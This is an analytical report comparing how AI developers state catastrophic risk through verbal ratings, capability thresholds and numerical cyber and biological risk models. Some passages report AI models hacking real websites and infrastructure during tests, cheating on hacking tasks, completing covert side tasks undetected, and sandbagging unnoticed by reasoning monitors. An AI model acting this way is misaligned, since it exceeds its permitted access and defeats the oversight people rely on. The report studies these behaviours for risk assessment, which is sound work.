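Evidence about Claim 1 has already shifted a little since the August report. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, but that finding is weaker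 evidence if the model is harder to monitor. The alignment rating in the system card is "low", the same as in August.

### More developers, more years

Absolute risk covers the whole industry, so calculating it means combining the risks across developers as well as pathways. With five developers, each with eight pathways that carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a year, there are forty pathways in total. If all are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18% a year.

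The table extends this to ten years, with the yearly chances unchanged and each year independent of the others.

| Relationship between the risks | One developer, one year | Five developers, one year | Five developers, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3.9% | 18% | 87% |
| Each developer's pathways always occur together, but developers are independent | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |
| All pathways at all developers always occur together | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

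The 87% is far too high to take literally. But even under the table's most favourable assumption, a yearly chance of 0.5% adds up to nearly 5% over ten years, and a developer could truthfully publish "0.5%" in each of those years.

The years may not be independent either, because the same unknown fact could make every year safe or every year dangerous. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI systems pose no risk and a 5% chance that they pose a 10% risk each year. The average risk for the first year is still 0.5%, but the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is 5% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 3.3%. If several years pass safely, the dangerous case becomes less likely, so the estimate should fall. It should fall less when new and more capable models are introduced, because a safe record with old models is only partial evidence about their successors.

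Developers are probably not independent, since they use similar methods and make similar mistakes. According to thezvi, Anthropic searched its old records after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and only then discovered that its own models had hacked real websites during tests. The two companies had failed to contain their models in similar ways, and neither company's safeguards were a backup for the other's. This makes the 18% too high for five developers, but it also means one mistake could do damage at several companies at once.

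### How a list of small gaps can hide a large total

Anthropic's method of arguing pathway by pathway goes back to its pilot report. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman, the report's first author, said the team made a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. It then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to show that the risk from each was low.

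Arguing this way is good for finding mistakes, but it makes the size of each risk depend on how finely the list is divided. A total risk of 4%, split equally, is 0.5% per pathway with eight pathways and 0.05% with eighty. With enough pathways, a report can truthfully call every one of the risks "very low". Two of Anthropic's current pathways, diffuse and targeted interference with safety research, could easily be one, and its February report had a separate section on "other pathways" for whatever the eight left out.

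The same problem arises when Anthropic's four risks are added together. When Anthropic judged in February that its activities passed a cost-benefit test, it relied on each of the four being "low". But the harm to weigh against the benefits is the combined risk from all four. If four independent risks are each between 1% and 10%, the chance that at least one materialises is between about 4% and 34%. Anthropic's four are not independent, because its description of the danger from automated research includes AI with "dangerous autonomous goals", which could also cause sabotage. The total could therefore be lower than if they were independent, but a reader who knows only that each is low can't tell by how much.

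The list can also be incomplete. Anthropic argues that its eight pathways are sufficient, which is why it rates *O* "low". thezvi replies that solving eight problems is little evidence about a ninth if the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind. He compares it to testing a model on questions it has already seen. The events at OpenAI seem to support him, since he thinks most of the harm there was incidental, not the deliberate sabotage that Anthropic's pathways describe. This case shows that serious failures can look quite different from those on the list, though one case at another company doesn't show that *O* is large.

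### Whether one overall judgement is better

Defenders of verbal ratings can reply that the alarming totals come from treating related risks as independent. This is a good objection to the 18% and 87% figures, which are useful mainly as warnings of how high the total would be if the risks were independent.

The pathways also share safeguards. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic made four general claims that weigh against sabotage "across the board", in addition to its arguments about each pathway. If a shared safeguard works, it reduces every risk on the list, and an assessor who rates each risk without fully accounting for it will overstate all eight. But when a shared safeguard fails, every pathway loses its protection.

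Defenders can also argue that one overall judgement is better than a sum of guesses. People find it hard to write very small numbers, so an assessor who thinks a pathway has a 0.01% chance of leading to a catastrophe may write 0.5% to be on the safe side. If she does this for eight pathways, her total is 3.9% when it should be 0.08%. An overall judgement also lets her include things that belong to no single pathway, such as a general sense that the company has been wrong too often lately.

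Anthropic did something like this in August 2026, when it rated the risk "low" although its claims pointed to "very low". Multiplying its factors would not have produced that rating.

But an overall judgement can also be a number, and it is easiest to check against the individual risks when they are numbers too. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the largest single risk or larger than the sum of all of them. If eight pathways are rated at 0.5% each, a total of 0.1% or 10% is a mistake, whether or not the risks are independent. With words, a reader can check only that the total isn't smaller than the largest risk, and only when the words are clearly in order. This is how thezvi caught the conflict between a "low" *E* and a "very low" total.

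Few commentators have discussed the formula itself. rud.is recommended the full report to readers with "a high tolerance for formal risk-decomposition prose" and then turned to the incidents. thezvi went through the claims one by one and ended up slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. He would be inclined to call the risk "medium". He also thinks nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so any conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey".

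## Capability levels instead of probabilities: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

Anthropic's "low" and "very low" are imprecise, but they are ratings of risk. Instead of rating risk, most other large developers publish one judgement on whether a model has reached a capability level, such as "High" or "Critical", and another on whether its safeguards are sufficient. Readers have to infer from these how likely a catastrophe is, or whose models are more dangerous.

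### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide whether it may develop and release a model. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI defines two capability levels in each area. A High model significantly increases existing dangers and needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model could create an unprecedented threat and needs safeguards even during development.

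| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
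| AI research | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Probability plays little part in these definitions. OpenAI tracks a capability only if severe harm from it is "plausible", among other criteria, but "plausible" here means that someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm, however unlikely. The framework does associate High biological ability with a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but it gives neither the size of the increase nor the starting rate, so it doesn't show how much extra harm OpenAI expects.

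OpenAI's levels originally described risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, referred to a model's "pre-mitigation level of risk", meaning the risk before safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI redefined the levels as capability thresholds and dropped "low" and "medium", which had played no part in its operations.

OpenAI still assesses residual risk, but internally. For a model that reaches High, staff compile a Safeguards Report that should include an assessment of the remaining risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then judges whether it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk, and senior management decides. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided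 that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The absolute risk that OpenAI accepts as sufficiently minimized could therefore change from year to year.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in the summer of 2026, to the cyber abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. The first public sign was a short post on 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of strong test results, the company had concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

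This statement is about what Astra can do, and it only loosely limits the probability of even that. An assessor can truthfully say she can't rule out that a model is Critical whether she thinks the probability is 5% or 90%. It can be right to act on a small probability. If leaving out extra precautions for a Critical model would do 50 times as much harm as taking them, they are worth taking once the probability that the model is Critical exceeds 2%. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, but readers can't infer from this how likely it thought the danger was.

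On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In under four weeks, OpenAI had gone from judging that Astra might meet the threshold to judging that it did, but the chance of harm did not necessarily change in the same way.

In an invented example, a severe cyberattack has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year if the model is Critical and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it isn't, given the safeguards of early August. An assessor who is 30% sure that the model is Critical estimates the risk at 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700. By September she is certain that it is Critical, but new safeguards have cut the risk from a Critical model to a tenth, or 1 in 10,000. The official level has gone up, while her estimate of the risk has fallen by almost three quarters.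 If the new safeguards had only halved the risk from a Critical model, her estimate would have risen to 1 in 2,000, and OpenAI's two announcements are consistent with either outcome.

#### The evidence for the level

Outsiders can argue about the Critical rating in detail because OpenAI published much of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff asked the model to break into a widely used, well-protected browser and gave it no expert ideas. After 29 hours, it broke into a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also gained control of an operating system within 12 hours.

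Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, showed less capability. Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, but a critic could argue that it was too high, since the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems.

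In biology, OpenAI treats Astra as High because the model passed the threshold on three of four tests. Most of these thresholds come from human performance. On a virology test, for example, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored about 56%. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra refused many questions and scored 63% against a threshold of 80%. As a precaution, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raises the score to 90%.

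The thresholds for Critical biological ability depend more on judgement. OpenAI set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it writes that setting one is "difficult". It still published them, including a threshold of 0.60 on a protein test where Astra scored 0.40. A company that publishes figures this uncertain can't consistently reject every risk estimate as false precision, though a test score at least has a known meaning.

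Testing also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Astra can control its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When testers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, the monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if the model did this without being told to. OpenAI has seen this behaviour largely under instruction, so it is not evidence that Astra hid abilities in the tests that set its level. But a model that did hide them could be assigned a level too low for its abilities.

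#### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI's figures about safeguards are measured frequencies. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This test covers the model without the filters that surround it in use, and its prompts were written to defeat earlier models. In another test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

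Zero failures is a good result, but it can't show that failures are as rare as catastrophes would have to be. A model that cheats on average once in 1,000 tests would have about a 74% chance of getting through 300 tests without cheating. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, puts Astra's reduced "monitorability" among the most important facts about its safety. The company thus named one way the risk had grown, but still judged the safeguards sufficient overall. Readers can't tell how much the weaker monitoring added to the risk or how close the total risk came to being too high.

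### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a similar system. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the first such level for weapons of mass destruction when it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Taken literally, this definition requires an estimate of both the probability and the size of the harm the model adds, but the company's reports instead give test results and a conclusion. In November 2025 it reported that its model Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level, although it had passed an "alert threshold", an early warning, in cyber. This implies that the model adds less than "severe" expected harm, but does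 not show how much less.

Meta comes closer to judging residual risk. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. Meta rates a model Critical, and stops development, if the model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned release. It rates a model High, and does not release it, if the model would help significantly without making a scenario possible. The Critical rating therefore takes safeguards into account. But because it depends on whether a scenario becomes possible, Meta would give a model the same rating whether it expected an attempt once a month or once a century.

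xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published numerical limits. Its August 2025 risk management framework includes "risk acceptance criteria" for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure contradict what they otherwise state as their belief.

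These are limits on test scores, not risk tolerances. The 1 in 20 is a share of test questions, while the chance of an attack also depends on how many people try, how much one answer helps them and how often they can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a request 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. The MASK limit is even less connected to catastrophe, since a model could be honest in the test and still help an attacker who asked openly. However, anyone with the same test and access to the model can check whether xAI has met these limits, which they could not do with a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize".

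### How SaferAI rated the frameworks

Safety frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare them even when they can't compare the risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all from the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took the criteria from a scheme that adapts practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this scheme, a company should state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm.

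They argue that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still has one, implicit in its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. Stating the tolerance would also let outsiders see when a company weakens its standards.

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and the authors found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. They would have accepted measurable qualitative conditions as well as numbers.

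A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. It would score 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances, and 75% in governance. One explanation is that AI companies can copy governance from other industries, while the methods for analysing this kind of risk are still being developed. The low scores for tolerances may therefore reflect a lack of methods as well as a lack of will.

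The scores have limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. They measure written commitments, not what companies do, and scoring requires judgement. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also helped create the scheme that the criteria come from. A low score on tolerances shows that a company does not follow nuclear industry practice, but it does not show that the company should. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since it was scored, so its 34% applies to an older version.

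### What the rules require

European, Californian and New York rules all require developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risk, but none requires them to publish a probability. The EU's code of practice allows estimates in words. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law.

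SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't say how probable such an incident must be to count as "foreseeable and material". The law also penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason not to volunteer a probability.

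OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European and Californian rules. In it, the company writes that "we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but for each risk it describes three tiers of capability in words. The second and third tiers for weapons and cyberattacks repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost exactly. OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify model capabilities", but they contain no quantities.

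OpenAI may well have numerical estimates that it doesn't publish. For European purposes, the document is only a public summary of a fuller framework, and the company says it records its reasons for accepting each model's risks. Regulators could ask for any such estimates, but the public can't count on seeing them.

### Three developers on one risk

People who want numbers argue that outsiders can't compare developers without them. The table shows what three companies have published about the danger of biological and chemical weapons.

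| Developer and date | Statement | What it rates | Does it count safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | "low" for known weapons; "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel ones | Risk | Yes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Astra is High but not Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | Ability, and adequacy of safeguards | Only in the second judgement |
| Google DeepMind, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro has not reached the first critical level | Ability | No |

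Nobody can rank the three companies by residual risk from these statements. The risk Anthropic calls "low" might be higher or lower than the risk OpenAI considers sufficiently minimised, and Google DeepMind's statement does not cover safeguards.

Capability levels are a weak basis even for ranking models from different developers by ability. Astra has reached OpenAI's first level and Gemini 3 Pro hasn't reached Google DeepMind's, but this doesn't show that Astra is more dangerous. OpenAI's level requires that a model give novices meaningful help with a known threat, while Google DeepMind's requires that it add expected harm on a severe scale, and a model could meet the first condition without meeting the second. Shared tests are a better basis for comparison. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran a virology test on Astra and earlier models, and OpenAI reports that Astra's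 57.8% was the highest score SecureBio had seen.

A ranking by ability may also be the reverse of a ranking by risk. Suppose Company A's model has reached a dangerous level and would carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards, but A's safeguards remove 99% of that risk, leaving 1 in 100,000. Company B's model is below the level and would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance without safeguards. B sees no need for strong safeguards and removes only half of the risk, leaving 1 in 20,000, which is five times A's.

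Probabilities would settle this example only if both companies had estimated the chance of the same event. OpenAI itself uses two thresholds for serious harm, thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the *Preparedness Framework* and more than 50 deaths in the document for regulators. Suppose attacks become half as frequent each time the number of deaths doubles. Attacks that kill at least 50 people would then be 40 times as frequent as attacks that kill at least 2,000. A company that reported a 1 in 10,000 chance of the smaller event would be reporting the same danger as one that reported a 1 in 400,000 chance of the larger.

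The comparability argument is right about residual risk, but numbers alone would not be enough. Developers would first have to agree on the harm, the period and whether the risk is marginal or absolute. Once they had, even a shared scale of words with fixed meanings would allow a rough ranking.

### The case for levels

The best argument for capability levels is that they are tied to actions. A figure of 1 in 5,000 leads to no action unless the company has decided how much risk is too much. OpenAI's levels come with instructions. When the company began to suspect that Astra was Critical, it tightened security around the model and monitored all of its tool use. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. At launch, the company limited access to Astra's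 most advanced cyber abilities.

Outsiders can also test a claim about ability before anyone gets hurt. A laboratory can give a model a well-protected browser and see within days whether the model can break into it. Testing an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 would take thousands of years.

The instructions left OpenAI a lot of discretion, though. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It had probably set the new standard by then, since its August post describes stricter requirements for Astra. But the framework had not defined that standard in advance, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met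 it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In mid-August, when it already suspected that Astra had done so, it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework.

Critical is the highest level, so OpenAI's next, stronger model will presumably be Critical in cyber as well, and the label won't show that anything has changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) suggests that the company has begun to rely on other judgements. OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. At each stage of development, it now asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This question is about residual risk, and OpenAI still answers it with a yes or no.

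## Numerical models of AI-assisted cyber and biological attack

OpenAI has published its judgement that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, but no estimate of how much risk remains. Researchers outside the companies have tried to calculate such estimates, and have got furthest with cyberattacks, where they could build on existing methods. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), cyber insurers have pushed for risk estimates in monetary terms, and a framework called FAIR already splits cyber risk into factors and simulates them to produce an expected yearly loss.

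SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' safety frameworks, has extended this approach to AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They object to capability levels because a company that doesn't measure risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

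### How SaferAI built its models

Murray and colleagues defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. They kept realistic scenarios that had often happened before and in which they expected AI to make a difference. In the scenario they document most fully, a criminal gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

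The yearly risk from such gangs is the product of the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

| Factor, without AI | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
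| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over firms that pay and firms that don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The low and high estimates are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the researchers think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

Nobody keeps a register of ransomware gangs, so the estimate starts from an assumed 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It treats 200 of these as ten-person gangs. Of those gangs, an estimated 40% go after firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the remainder break in by the route in the scenario, which leaves about ten gangs. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are guesses.

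To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides cyberattacks into 14 kinds of step. They judged 11 of these necessary in this scenario and estimated the gang's chance of completing each one, given that it had completed those before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. The baseline risk is then 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

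#### From a test score to a risk

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues tied each factor to one of two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts questions such as how likely a gang would be to get into the firm's network if the gang's AI could do every task up to a given one.

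Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and answered again. This form of elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from people, is slow because a single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. SaferAI's earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered just one step of an attack on a large American company.

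Human experts estimated only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Drawing them all from one expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest. Repeating this 100,000 times produced a distribution of possible yearly losses.

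### What the simulation produced

The most detailed figures for small-firm ransomware come from the simulated experts. "Late-2025 AI" means the best systems at the time of the study, which could complete 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

| Estimate | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, late-2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of success, AI that can do every task | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
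| Damage per year, late-2025 AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Damage per year, AI that can do every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline damage of $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the most likely damage with late-2025 AI, $103 million, is the most common result of a simulation. These methods can give very different results. For the chance of success, multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values for each step gives about 11%, but the most likely value for the whole attack is 1.6%. The similar damage figures therefore don't show that AI made no difference.

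Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, and find that late-2025 AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario.

When the researchers combined all the factors, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. A minority of very high values pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their distribution.

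### Why the average can be far above the median

An invented example shows how this happens. It has three factors, each with three possible values that the assessor thinks are equally likely.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |

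The median of the 27 combinations is 100 × 5% × $1 million = $5 million a year. The average is about $25 million, and 21 of the 27 results are below it, because a few combinations with high damage, up to $200 million, raise the average.

The assessor can find out which factor affects the average most by fixing each one in turn at its middle value. Fixing either the number of attacks or the chance of success lowers the average only to about $22 million, while fixing the damage per success lowers it to about $7 million. She would therefore learn most by studying the damage per success.

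Suppose a colleague agrees with all her middle values but is more confident about damage, and puts it between $0.5 million and $2 million. The median is still $5 million, but the average drops to about $8 million. This effect probably explains part of an odd result in SaferAI's study, where AI seemed to reduce the risk from ransomware against large firms and from state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the average.

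A developer that publishes a figure would therefore have to say whether it is an average, a median or a most likely value. If a regulator tolerated up to $10 million in harm a year, the assessor's median would be within that limit but her average would exceed it. The average is the figure to use for expected harm.

### Biological attack

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because they think determined criminals can get round most current safeguards. They therefore estimate the risk before safeguards, not the residual risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a calculation that includes safeguards and could apply to biological weapons or other kinds of misuse.

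The developer first estimates the risk without its AI assistant, based on the time an attack would take and the number of novices willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk with the assistant and lowers that estimate according to how long testers took to find weaknesses in the safeguards. The developer's marginal risk is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant, and the developer could express it in deaths a year.

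In the invented figures below, each person who makes the attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people.

| Situation | Time needed | People per year willing to spend it | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 5 years | 2 | 20 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1 year | 20 | 200 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 4 years | 3 | 30 |

The safeguards remove most of the added risk, leaving a marginal risk of 10 deaths a year. But if five people were willing to spend four years, instead of three, the marginal risk would be 30 deaths. The developer would have to guess how many such people there are, because there have been too few biological attacks to produce statistics like those on the ransomware industry.

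Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, also simulate biological misuse. They divide an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and calculate a score "meant to be analogous to expected casualties per incident". A cumulative version is meant to resemble expected casualties over a period, such as a year in the United States. The scores are for comparing threats and are not forecasts of deaths.

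Luca Righetti of GovAI has written a paper on turning capability evaluations into assessments of bioterrorism risk. SaferAI cites it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper that describes SaferAI's general method.

### The charge of false precision

Critics say such figures look more exact than the evidence allows. Murray and colleagues largely agree. They list the weaknesses at length and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

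The nine scenarios modelled don't cover all cybercrime, so adding them up would not give the total risk. The models also omit wholly new kinds of attack, because nobody can describe them yet. They leave out improvements in defence too, including defenders' own use of AI, which would make the estimates too high. The total could therefore be too low or too high.

The experts also had to answer questions that no one has the experience to answer. No data link scores on either set of tasks to success in real attacks. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, although the question was about how much AI would help. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's should have given wider ranges. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relation to the distance from the group.

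The test scores are sometimes a poor guide to the factor they are used to estimate. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests how well AI can deceive people, yet the scenario with the largest increase in estimated risk from late-2025 AI is one in which amateurs trick firms by email. Murray and colleagues tied the size of ransoms to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, but they doubt that ransom size depends much on the skills either benchmark tests.

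The study's biggest limitation for the question of whether developers should publish figures for catastrophic risk is that it models much smaller harms. These ransomware attacks cause an average of under $1 million in damage each, while California's SB 53 starts at $1 billion for a single incident and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. The researchers had plenty of real attacks to work from because the attacks are small and common. They say that rare, extreme losses may contribute much of the expected harm and that their method doesn't model those losses separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed some amount, which is closer to what a developer would need to state about a catastrophe.

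### Asking experts for the answer directly

Some critics accept numbers but question breaking the estimate into parts. They have suggested that SaferAI instead show experts a new AI model, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year.

One of the critics' reasons is that simply multiplying the estimates for each step leaves out how people react. If attacks became very profitable, many more criminals would try them, and victims losing a lot of money would spend more on defence. Experts can allow for this when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate one step of an attack. The critics also distrust the agreement that experts reach on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI has settled that question itself by choosing the model.

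SaferAI answers that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research on elicitation favours asking such questions. Experts who estimate the total risk may each have a different attack in mind, so their answers can differ even when they agree about the facts. Splitting up the risk also shows where it comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. But SaferAI accepts that it may lose accuracy when it combines the steps, and it hasn't tested which approach does better. It would like to use both and compare the results.

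GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models the risk from worms that damage data. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. The model breaks the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack, and the resulting damage. GovAI suggests that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite hacking tools, the added damage could plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

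GovAI also asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about the overall risk. When they assumed this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

A two- to fivefold rise means that AI accounts for between half and four-fifths of the new total. The survey therefore implies added damage of at least several billion dollars a year, which is consistent with the model. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because respondents had access to an interim version of the report. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos models existed, and the results depend on an assumption about what attackers can do. Estimating the actual risk would require multiplying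 the results by the probability that the assumption is true.

Still, $10 billion is above California's threshold for catastrophic harm. GovAI's respondents gave probabilities for an event on that scale without having to estimate each step of an attack.

### What a range adds

The usual reply to the charge of false precision is that an estimate can be a range. The simulated experts' estimate for late-2025 AI runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. Readers can see from that range how uncertain the estimate is, but they could not see the same uncertainty if a company called the risk "low".

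This is a good reply to the objection that numbers always exaggerate what their authors know. It doesn't fully answer the objection that the model is wrong, because a range includes only the doubts its authors put into it. The ransomware range doesn't allow for attacks nobody has thought of, and human experts would have made it wider. An author can raise her average to allow for the chance that her model is wrong, but she has to guess that chance.

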